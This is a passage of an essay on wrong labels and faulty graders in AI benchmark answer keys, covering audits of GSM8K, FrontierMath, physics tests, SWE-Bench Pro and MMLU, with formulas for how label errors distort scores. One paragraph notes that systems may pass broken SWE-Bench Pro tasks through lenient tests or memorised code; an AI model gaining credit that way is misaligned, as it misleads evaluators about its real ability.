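His main example dates from 1995, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana was helping to develop models to decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The labels recorded whether earlier patients had died. Caruana's neural network did well. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as the greater risk about 86% of the time. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

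In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given asthmatics low priority and withheld that treatment.

Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, and 5% of asthmatics die under intensive care, but 15% of asthmatics would die under ordinary care. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthmatics matches the labels, but its estimate is 10 percentage points too low for a doctor deciding who needs a bed, because the doctor needs to know the risk if all patients received the same ordinary care.

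Tal distinguishes this from errors that better record-keeping or a better test can fix, such as a clerk recording a death as a survival or a diagnostic test missing a disease. More data from the same hospital would not have helped with the asthma patients, because the hospital would have kept treating them differently. The remedy is to specify exactly what should be equal in the imagined comparison, then study how actual practice departs from it, as metrologists do with clocks.

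He concludes that agreement with the labels overstates a model's accuracy from the decision-maker's point of view. That is probably right for models trained on the same kind of labels, since they learn the peculiarities of those labels. But a model that correctly gave asthmatics a high risk would disagree with the recorded deaths, and its score would be too low. The right target also depends on the user. An official who wants to forecast next winter's deaths under current practice should use the actual death rate, which the labels do record.

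A drawback of the proposal is that an accuracy figure for such a target depends on assumptions about causes, because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under different care. Tal wants developers to report the figure with a margin of uncertainty, but acknowledges that methods for doing so in machine learning are still at an early stage.

### What answer keys could borrow

Most answer keys list one label per item without stating its uncertainty. They seldom come with a second, independently made key or a record of how each label connects to what would make it true. Their makers could supply much of this.

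Uncertainty is probably the easiest. If a panel voted on each item, the makers can publish the votes, so that users can tell a label with 11 votes out of 21 from one with 20. But a vote share is not the probability that a label is true, because panelists can make the same mistakes, as the German dermatologists tended to. A metrologist would list such a shared bias separately from the scatter in the votes.

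Rechecking a random sample of items gives an estimate of the whole key's error rate. If 8 of 200 labels are wrong, the estimated rate is 4%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 8%. If every item has one right answer, a system's score against the key differs from its score against the right answers by at most the key's true error rate, because each wrong label can change the result on only one item. If that rate is 8%, a system that scored 90% against the key could have a true score anywhere from 82% to 98%.

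If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, the measured gap between two systems' accuracies can be off by as much as $2e$. On an item with a wrong label, one system might match the label while the other gives the right answer, so correcting the label lowers the first system's score by one item and raises the second's by one. With a 4% error rate, label errors could therefore account for all of a 7-point lead. Errors will rarely line up so badly, but people who rank systems by tenths of a point are ignoring them.

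An independent second key takes more work, though its makers need not cover every item. They should work from the same definition without seeing the first key, and preferably use other evidence. The answers to the repeated questions in Taiwan's examinations would not qualify if officials had copied the old ones, and neither would the outputs of a network trained on the first key. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, notes that what a learned instrument measures depends on its training data and on modelling choices that its users often can't inspect. Such a network may therefore repeat the errors it is meant to find.

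When two keys disagree, their makers face the same choice as the two laboratories with the bath. Some of the differences between the biopsy key and the dermatologists' key are surely errors, but others may arise because the first describes the tissue and the second describes what doctors can see in a photograph.

A chain of comparisons is possible for many factual labels. For a melanoma, the makers could record which pathologist examined the tissue, which criteria they used, and how often other pathologists agreed in similar cases. Anyone who found a fault at one link would then know which labels to recheck. Makers need to keep these records from the beginning, since users of the mushroom dataset can no longer tell which "poisonous" mushrooms were actually of unknown edibility. Makers could also record what decision the labels are meant to inform, which would at least make a mismatch like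 the one in the asthma case easier to notice. If they later revised the benchmark, users could tell from the records whether the makers had corrected the old labels or changed the task.

The comparison with metrology has limits. A thermometer that is off by 0.1 °C is nearly right, but "nevus" is not nearly right for a melanoma, so a label's uncertainty is the chance that it is wrong, not a small margin around it. Some properties also have no agreed definition at the top of the chain. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that concepts such as poverty are too varied for a single scale, and that people should use different measures for different purposes. Offensiveness is probably similar. A second panel can show whether the first panel's ratings are repeatable, but if the panels disagree, there may be no better standard to check them against.

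## What audits of answer keys have found

Few makers of AI tests publish an error rate for their answer keys, so most of what we know about wrong labels comes from audits, in which someone rechecks the items. Audits before 2026 typically found faults in 5 to 10% of a test's items. Several audits in 2026 found faults in at least a quarter of the items, partly because newer tests are harder to write and partly because AI systems can now help check them.

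### Three faults

A system can lose a mark through no fault of its own in three ways.

- Key error: the answer key has the wrong answer. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, give an example from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Four girls raise 750, 430, 700 and 300 dollars, which makes 2,180. The key has 2,280 because its author added 400 for the last girl.
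- Flawed item: the question has no single right answer. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found a question in the test PRISM-Physics about how long an electron took to reach a detector. It offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds but gives no distance or speed. The key has 33.
- Grader error: the output agrees with a correct label, but the grader doesn't recognise this. In PHYBench, another physics test, the key gives the tension in a rope as $\sqrt{6}P/18$. A model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, which is the same quantity, and the grader gave it zero.

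A key error needs a new label, and a flawed item needs to be reworded or removed. A grader error only requires repairing the grader and rescoring the stored outputs. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a scoring program for legal questions that accepted only 8 or 9 of each model's 96 answers. After a repair, it accepted 87 to 91, with the same outputs and labels.

An error in the answer key can be hard to distinguish from a flawed question. One question in UGPhysics is whether a lightly damped particle on a spring can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner than a critically damped one. The key's answer is no. But a lightly damped particle can reach that position sooner and overshoot it, so the key is wrong about the question as written. Critical damping is the quickest way to settle without overshooting, so if the question's author meant "settle", the key is right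 and the wording is at fault. Ansari and colleagues put both faults in one category, "benchmark error".

### The effect on a score

Suppose every question on a test has four options and one right answer, and a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong. A system with true accuracy $a$ can earn a mark by giving the right answer where the label is right. It can also earn one by giving a wrong answer where the label is wrong, if it happens to choose the same wrong option as the key. If its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, then

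$$\text{observed score} = (1-e)\,a + \frac{e(1-a)}{3}$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $e = 0.05$, the observed score is about 90.3%. A perfect system would score 95%. A system that scored 97% on this test would have to match wrong labels on at least 2% of the items.

As systems improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent failures. The system with 95% accuracy appears to fail 9.7% of the items, and about half of those apparent failures are correct answers. For a system with 60% accuracy on the same test, the share is only about 7%.

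We can rewrite the formula as $e/3 + (1 - 4e/3)\,a$, so a more accurate system still gets a higher expected score as long as fewer than 75% of the labels are wrong. With 5% wrong labels, the gaps between systems' scores shrink by about 7%, and their order changes only by chance.

This holds only if the wrong labels are independent of the systems' strengths and mistakes, and often they are not. Key-makers probably make more mistakes on hard questions, and those mistakes mainly lower the scores of the strongest systems, because few others answer such questions correctly. A system may also repeat the key-maker's mistake. In one task described in *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), the key contained an incorrect speed from a paper. The twelve models that gave the right speed scored 49.82%, while the two that gave the paper's figure scored 100%.

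The most striking change in ranking occurred on GSM8K, where, according to Truong and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after the test was revised. A few wrong labels could hardly have caused this if they were independent of the systems' answers. The most likely cause is the grader, which rejected "$7.00" where the key had 7, although the question itself gave prices in that format. The team found faults in about 30 of the first hundred questions: 28 grader errors, one key error and one ambiguous question. A grader like this marks answers wrong for their format, so its errors fall mostly on the systems that use that format.

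Scores can be unsound even when the ranking of models is stable. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to re-grade four models' rejected answers to questions about images. The models' order changed on only two tests, by one swap each. But on one test, ST-VQA, re-grading raised scores by 9.2 points on average, much more than the 1.4 points that had separated the two closest models.

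### Earlier audits

Truong and colleagues trace these audits back to Northcutt and colleagues (2021), who found wrong labels in ten popular test sets and showed that even a small share of wrong labels can change rankings. MMLU-Redux, which re-annotated part of a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, estimated that 6.49% of the items were faulty. In 2025 another team published "platinum" versions of older tests that the best systems had nearly mastered, so that the remaining failures were more likely to be the systems' own mistakes. The team marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid.

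Truong and colleagues then found 16 more faulty questions in GSM8K by looking for odd patterns of results. If a test measures one ability, systems that answer one question correctly should be more likely to answer any other correctly, so a question that the better systems tend to fail is suspicious. Reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine tests and, on the worst test, confirmed faults in 42.

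The method can also flag a sound question that needs an unusual skill, so somebody still has to judge each case. In one question from a Thai exam, a doctor is running to an emergency when the national anthem starts and everyone is expected to stand still. According to the answer key, the doctor should keep running but take a route where nobody will see. The reviewer classed the question as ambiguous because taking the quickest route seems at least as good. But if the examiners wanted to test knowledge of Thai social expectations, the label may be right.

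### FrontierMath: from 5% to 42%

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly secret mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. OpenAI funded it. Mathematicians reviewed every problem before release. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a second version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of 350, or 42% of the set. Scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's news summary, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

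The gap between 5% and 42% suggests that reviewing a random sample can underestimate a key's error rate. The margin of error accounts for chance in which problems were sampled, but not for mistakes that reviewers miss. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and someone who only reads the solution can easily overlook a wrong step. The two figures may also measure somewhat different things, because the 42% presumably includes some corrections that left the answer unchanged.

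### Six physics tests

Ansari and colleagues had physics professors and graduate students, most at Yale, check six physics tests. Three of the tests draw on textbooks, examinations and similar exercises. The other three contain original questions written by experts: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol before and after the audit. It also gives the auditors' verdicts on the model's apparent errors or, for the last two tests, on the questions themselves.

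| Test | Questions | Score before | Score after | Key errors and flawed items | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
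| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases were the model's own errors. For example, in one problem the model correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors.

On HLE-Physics, the whole rise seems to come from removing questions. The model got about 96 of 202 questions right before the audit (47.3%) and about 91 of 116 after it (78.7%). The model had failed the 86 removed questions in an earlier run. If those questions were faulty, removing them was right and the new score is the better measure, but the new score depends almost entirely on the 86 judgments that they were faulty.

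CMT-Benchmark provides stronger evidence. The reviewers checked all 50 questions, including those the model had passed, and repaired 29 of the 30 faulty ones. They used the same grader before and after the repairs.

CritPt's official answers are secret, so the reviewers solved 56 of its 70 challenges and used their own answers as the key. The model scored 82.6% against that key before anyone repaired a question. Even if it had failed all 14 remaining challenges, it would have scored about 66% on the full set, twice the published figure. So the official key, its grader or the conditions of the two runs (such as the tools the model could use) must account for much of the gap. Ansari and colleagues also mention a separate audit by Anthropic, whose experts corrected 31 CritPt problem statements. A later Anthropic model scored 88.4% on the corrected version. The two teams used different models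 and corrections, but both found a much higher score than the published ones, which is reassuring.

### An AI auditor for 168 benchmarks

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major issue, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in tests of safety and alignment.

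Some of these faults rarely occur in ordinary question-and-answer tests, because an item for an AI agent also includes a working computer environment. In one of the paper's examples, a task requires the agent to inspect a project's history with a program that isn't installed.

The researchers checked 56 of the major findings by hand and judged 73% fully right and 91% at least partly right. If those shares held across all the benchmarks, the reported rate of 25.7% would fall to about 19 to 23%. But the auditor also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently proposed fixes for 21 issues, and a version of the auditor that could also read recorded attempts clearly identified 14 of them. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one.

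### When tests are the key

When a programming benchmark uses tests as its answer key, those tests can reject good code or accept bad code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that draws its tasks from the history of real software projects and requires a system to write code that passes hidden tests.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. In one broken task, the instructions specify exact spacing and show one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two, so a system that follows the instructions fails.

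Most of the fault types lower scores, but tests that check too little raise them by passing incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

The best systems passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give a system only 70%, so at least 10 percentage points of the best scores must come from broken tasks. Systems may have passed these because the tests were too lenient, or by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the original code from their training data. Without examining the passing solutions, we can't tell whether repairing the benchmark would raise or lower the best scores.

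### How reliable are the auditors?

Auditors assign labels too, such as "key error" or "model error", and like other annotators, they sometimes disagree. In the physics audit, two reviewers independently classified 196 questions and disagreed on 56 (28.6%). A third review settled each dispute. In 34 of the 56, one reviewer blamed the question or its label and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. The other 22 disputes, 11% of the 196 questions, were about whether the model was wrong.

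Even 11% is a lot when the final count of model errors is so low. On HLE-Physics, the reviewers split between benchmark error and model error on 13 questions, and the audit ended with 8 model errors. Keeping up to 13 more questions in the test as model errors could have lowered the corrected score from 78.7% to about 71%, which is still far above 47.3%.

The physics PhD students who reviewed four of the tests also saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review. A fluent but wrong argument could have influenced them. OpenAI's engineers had to form their own view before reading the automated analysis, which seems better.

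*From Small to Large* (2026) hid the systems' answers from its auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, which examined 612 medical questions. Whenever the auditor objected to a published label, a second reviewer tried to defend it. Of 136 objections, 125 survived. Removing those 125 questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. But no doctor had checked the verdicts, and if both reviewers were language models, they might share a misconception.

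An audit can also contain grading errors. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program meant to test whether small changes in format altered a model's results. On one benchmark, the program could read only 44% of the model's answers and counted the rest as wrong, so changes in the apparent score between formats partly reflected how well the program could read the answers.

### Reviewing only the failures

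For the four physics tests other than CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. They did this to save the experts' time, but it means that the review itself could only raise the model's score. Suppose a system has $C$ marks on $N$ questions. Reviewers look at its failures, give it credit for $g$ of them, and remove another $r$ questions as faulty. Then

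$$\frac{C+g}{N-r} \;\ge\; \frac{C}{N}$$

Reviewing a failed question can raise the score but cannot lower it, so even a reviewer who tossed a coin for each question would raise it. The rise in scores after these reviews is therefore not evidence of faulty questions, but the reviewers' reasons for individual verdicts are.

Reviewing only the questions a system failed can inflate its score, partly because the flawed questions it passed stay in the test. Suppose a test has 80 sound questions, of which a system answers 48 correctly, and 20 flawed ones, of which it matches the key on 10. Its score is 58%. If reviewers remove all the flawed questions, the score becomes 48 out of 80, or 60%. If they review only the failures, they remove only 10 of the flawed questions, and the score becomes 58 out of 90, or about 64%.

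Reviewing only one system's failures also favours that system. The audit removed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5 may have passed some of them. Of these three systems, GPT-5.6-Sol ranked first on two of the four tests before the audit and on all four afterwards. On PHYBench it went from last, 20 points behind Gemini, to first. The audit also replaced the PHYBench grader, which probably explains much of that change, but the published scores don't separate the effect of the new grader from that of removing questions.

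Medical researchers know this problem as discrepant analysis. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* describes a procedure in which a laboratory runs a new test and an established one on every specimen, then uses a third test only where those two disagree. Suppose 100 people have an infection. A culture detects 60 of them and a new DNA test detects 80, and their misses are independent, so both tests miss 8 people. A perfect third test then confirms every infection that only one test found, which brings the known total to 92. The DNA test found 80 of those 92, so its sensitivity (the share of infected people it detects) appears to be 87%. The true figure is 80%, because the 8 people missed by both tests never received the third test and were left out of the total.

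Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, called discrepant analysis unscientific because it breaks the basic principle that the new test should have no part in deciding who has the disease. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, says that experts typically advise against it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* discusses its problems in an appendix. In a one-sided audit of an answer key, the system under test likewise helps decide which labels stand, because the labels it matches are never reviewed.

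The bias may be small for simple key errors. In the four-option example with 95% accuracy and 5% wrong labels, the system matches a wrong label on fewer than 1 item in 1,000. The bias is more serious for flawed items, where a system may often guess what the key-maker had in mind, and for mistakes that systems and key-makers share.

The remedy is to review some of the passes as well. *From Small to Large* included 60 randomly chosen questions that all twelve models had answered correctly, and mixed them with the others so that the auditor couldn't tell which they were. By contrast, *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a new mathematics test whose question writers, in their last round of checks, reviewed only questions that no model had solved. A language model had reviewed every question earlier, but a wrong label that any model happened to match would not have got this final check.

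### Freezing or revising a key

When an audit finds faults in a test, its makers have to decide whether to change the test. The main argument for leaving it unchanged is that scores stay comparable. If one model scored 60% in 2025 and another scores 75% on a revised key in 2026, we can't tell how much of the difference is progress. Often nobody can rerun the older model, because its developer has withdrawn it. A fixed key also makes self-serving revisions less likely, since a company has more reason to look for faults in the questions its own models fail.

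Revisions also introduce new faults. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three language models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten questions had at least one flaw that the original did not. These were flaws in how the questions were written, which don't necessarily make the labels wrong.

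The main argument for revising an answer key is that an unrevised key increasingly measures the wrong thing as systems improve, until a system can score higher than a perfect one only by repeating the key's mistakes. Ansari and colleagues add that developers who train systems to do well on faulty tests risk rewarding wrong answers and penalising correct reasoning.

Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different uses of a score. Comparing two systems requires using the same key for both, while measuring how much physics a system can do requires a correct key. Benchmark makers can support both uses by publishing numbered versions. Epoch AI kept the first version of FrontierMath available and, according to the backlist summary, rescored some notable models on the second. Stanford AI Lab, where Truong and several colleagues work, recommends regular revision of this kind in place of "publish-and-forget".

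How much work a new version takes depends on the fault. If the answer key or the grader was wrong, the makers can rescore old outputs, provided they kept them. If the question itself needed repair, systems have to attempt it again. For example, one CritPt challenge asked for an energy without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two answers differ by a factor of four. The reviewer added the missing formula, so an old output that used the other convention would now be marked wrong, even though it was a reasonable answer to the original question.

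If an audit finds too many errors, a test's makers or users may prefer to drop it. OpenAI had already dropped an earlier test, SWE-bench Verified, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. After auditing SWE-Bench Pro, it withdrew that recommendation and called for new tests written by experienced developers.

If nobody can run an old system again and nobody kept its outputs, researchers can only roughly estimate its score on the revised version. They can run several current systems on both versions and adjust the old system's score by the amount the current systems' scores changed. The estimate is rough because a revision affects systems differently. On UGPhysics, for example, the physics audit raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score by 9 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 4.

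## When a model contradicts the key

Many audits start with questions that a model has failed. An expert can take hours to recheck one, so it helps to know how likely the key is to be wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives an estimate.

### The arithmetic of a mismatch

As before, a four-option test has a fraction $e$ of wrong labels, and a model has true accuracy $a$. We assume for now that the model's mistakes are independent of the key-maker's and spread evenly across the three wrong options.

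Where the label is right, the model contradicts it only by making a mistake, which has probability $1-a$. Where the label is wrong, the model contradicts it unless it happens to choose the same wrong option, which has probability $(1-a)/3$. So

$$P(\text{key wrong}\mid\text{mismatch})=\frac{e\left(1-\frac{1-a}{3}\right)}{e\left(1-\frac{1-a}{3}\right)+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

With $e = 0.05$ and $a = 0.90$, this is 0.0483 / (0.0483 + 0.0950), or about 34%. With $a = 0.98$, it is 0.0497 / (0.0497 + 0.0190), or about 72%. The table gives the expected counts on a test of 1,000 questions with 50 wrong labels.

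| Model's true accuracy | Right labels it contradicts | Wrong labels it contradicts | Chance that a mismatch is a key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 380 | 43 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 48 | 34% |
| 95% | 48 | 49 | 51% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 84% |

As models improve, their disagreements with the key are more likely to be the key's errors, because a better model makes far fewer mistakes of its own but contradicts only slightly more of the wrong labels. When a model with 60% accuracy contradicts the key, the model is usually wrong. At about 95% accuracy, the model makes mistakes about as often as the key-maker did, so the two are about equally likely to be wrong. At 98%, the error is more likely to be in the key.

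Correcting the key makes the model the more likely source of a mismatch again. If an audit cuts the share of wrong labels to 0.5%, the key is wrong in only about 20% of mismatches with the 98%-accurate model.

The assumed 5% is about right for MMLU. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) applied an earlier re-annotation to 5,984 MMLU questions. The re-annotation had flagged 374 of them (6.25%) as faulty, with a rate of 4.7% in STEM subjects and 7.0% in the others. If every flagged question had a wrong key, the key would be wrong in 32% of mismatches with a 90%-accurate model in STEM subjects and 42% in the others. Some of the faults were probably in the question rather than the key, so the true figures would be a little lower.

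These are averages, and individual questions can differ greatly from them. A model that is right on 98% of a test may be right only half the time on its hardest questions. If 5% of the labels on those questions are wrong, only 8% of the mismatches there involve a key error. The source of the label also matters. If the key-maker had a biopsy and the model saw only a photograph, both $e$ and $a$ should be lower.

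### Twelve models against MMLU

A December 2026 study tested something close to this calculation. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option, which differed from the key.

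*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, an expert review that had already found errors in 34 of those 69 keys. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six questions unresolved. So the key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a different answer from the models.

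One disputed question was about an American purchase of an entertainment system made in China. The key's answer was that US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces) both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The standard formula shows that they were right:

$$\text{GDP} = \text{consumption} + \text{investment} + \text{government purchases} + \text{net exports}$$

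If a household spends \$500 on the imported system, consumption rises by \$500 and net exports fall by \$500. The two changes cancel, as they should, because US production has not changed. Whoever wrote the key probably remembered the fall in net exports but forgot the rise in consumption.

Even if all six unresolved keys turn out to be right, 63 of the 69 unanimous contradictions (91%) were errors in the key. The 34 older cases are the better evidence, because reviewers found those errors long before these models existed. Yue and Vance probably knew the models' answers when they judged the other 35.

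A reviewer who checked only unanimous contradictions would also have missed 60% of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the study, and the twelve models unanimously contradicted only 34 of them. A single dissenting model breaks unanimity, so even accurate models often fail to reach it. If twelve independent models were each right on 93% of such questions, all twelve would be right on only 42%.

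A model may also repeat MMLU's wrong answers because it memorised them in training. The benchmark has been public for years. *From Small to Large* tested for similar memorisation by showing models only the answer options of medical questions and asking them to reconstruct the questions. The strongest models succeeded on about one question in four. They may have inferred some of these from distinctive options, but many had probably been in their training data. If a model has memorised a label, its agreement is poor evidence that the label is right.

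### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers train models on much of the same text, using similar methods, and the models often make the same mistakes. When twelve models agree on an answer that contradicts the key, they may therefore all be wrong. If models with 90% accuracy made their mistakes independently, all twelve would almost never choose the same wrong option, and their agreement would be close to proof of an error in the key.

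In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) compared three fairly small models in pairs on MMStar, a test of 1,500 four-option questions about images. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. After the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the figure was 26–27%.

"Wrong" here means different from the key, so some of the mistakes the models share may be correct answers. On 134 questions, all the readable answers were the same option, which differed from the label. The researchers call these only candidates for label errors, for people to settle. They also admit that an early version of their program sometimes replaced a model's answer with the label itself. Fixing the program multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven.

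Dependence this large greatly changes the calculation. If two models with 90% accuracy make independent mistakes on the test with 50 wrong labels among 1,000, they choose the same wrong option on about 3 of the 950 correctly labeled questions. On about 41 of the 50 mislabeled questions, they give the same answer and it contradicts the key. So when two such models agree on an answer that contradicts the key, the key is wrong about 93% of the time.

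Suppose that when one model makes a mistake, the other also makes one 60% of the time, and that they then choose the same wrong option 70% of the time, roughly as on MMStar. They will jointly contradict about 40 right labels and 44 wrong ones, so the key is wrong in only about 53% of these cases. If the second model were an exact copy of the first, its agreement would leave the figure at 34%.

When twelve models all contradict a label, this is strong evidence that the label is wrong only if all twelve rarely share a mistake on a correctly labeled question. In Yue and Vance's study, this happened on at most the six unresolved questions, or about 1 in 900, which is why unanimity worked so well there. It may work much worse on a harder test or with weaker models.

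It also matters whether the models choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, that all 37 models got wrong. The key was right on most of these. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" option, and six of those seven questions had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

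Shared mistakes can come from the training text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes 59 questions based on published texts, such as EU laws, whose errors were later officially corrected. Five models answered from memory. When they committed to one version, they gave the erroneous one in 57 of 127 answers, and on three questions all five did. One of those questions was about a rule on plastics that touch food. All five models said a certain test was optional, as in the original text, but the corrected text makes it mandatory. A key based on the corrected law would be right even though all five models contradicted it.

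Shared errors can also come from the instructions. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search American companies' annual reports for certain conditions in loan agreements. About 1 in 20 of the sampled reports in which all four found nothing did contain a qualifying condition. All 16 misses in the sample came from rules that the models shared, such as which parts of a report they read. A fifth model under the same rules would probably have missed them too.

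### Unanimous but wrong medical answers

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers from one small model. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, the eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, which is much harder, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Samples from one model can share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight doctors.

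The researchers then looked for medical documents that contradicted each unanimous answer, showed them to the model and sampled eight new answers. Across three tests, the majority answer changed in 14–27% of the cases where the model had been wrong, but in only 3–6% of those where it had been right. Instructing the model to argue the other side, without any documents, changed none of the 746 answers on MedQA. A change after seeing contradictory documents is therefore some evidence that the original answer was wrong, although most wrong answers did not change.

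Letting models confer can make unanimity less reliable. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), models answered medical questions separately and then again after consulting one another. In three versions of the procedure, the share of questions on which they were unanimous and wrong rose from 5–15% to 21–26%. Anyone using agreement as evidence against a key should therefore collect the answers before the models see each other's.

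In both studies, an answer counts as "wrong" if it differs from the dataset's key. If 5% of MedQA's labels were wrong and the model's mistakes were unrelated to them, about 36 of the 100 "wrong" unanimous answers would be due to label errors. Counter-evidence should rarely change those answers, since most of them are right. The test may therefore expose real mistakes better than its figures suggest.

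The consultation study addressed this problem by excluding 192 questions, out of 11,094, on which at least 90% of the models' answers agreed on the same option against the key. Every effect kept its direction. The exclusion probably removed some real mistakes shared by the models along with the errors in the key, so it is a fairly demanding check.

### Finding wrong labels with item response theory

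A count of how many models contradict a label ignores which models they are. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use both. Item response theory is a set of statistical models that examiners use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. In the version that Land and Bikel chose, a model with ability $\theta$ matches the label on item $i$ with probability

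$$P_i(\theta)=c_i+\frac{d_i-c_i}{1+\exp(-s_i(\theta-b_i))}$$

Here $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $s_i$ is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. The floor $c_i$ is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, which is about 1/4 if it guesses among four options. The ceiling $d_i$ is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. On a sound item $d_i$ should be close to 1. If the label is wrong, $d_i$ should be close to 0, because the strongest models should almost never match it.

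Their procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, and remove the items on which all the models that generate text gave the same answer or there was no clear favourite.
2. Estimate each model's ability from items on which the better models do better.
3. Fit the curve to each remaining item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0.
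4. Flag the item if the curve with the ceiling at 0 fits better, which means that models match the label less often as they get stronger.

The method flagged 874 items, about 5%. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels, not counting items on which the better answer was a matter of taste. In one flagged item, models had to choose the better of two responses to a question about business etiquette in Japan. The response labelled as better included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. An older automatic judge had apparently chosen it because it was longer.

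A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models contradict the label, reached 91.5% on the same measure. Most of the information therefore seems to come from strong models disagreeing with the label, and the curves improve the ranking somewhat. The curve-based method also needs many models. With seven instead of 114, its precision on the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% to 71%.

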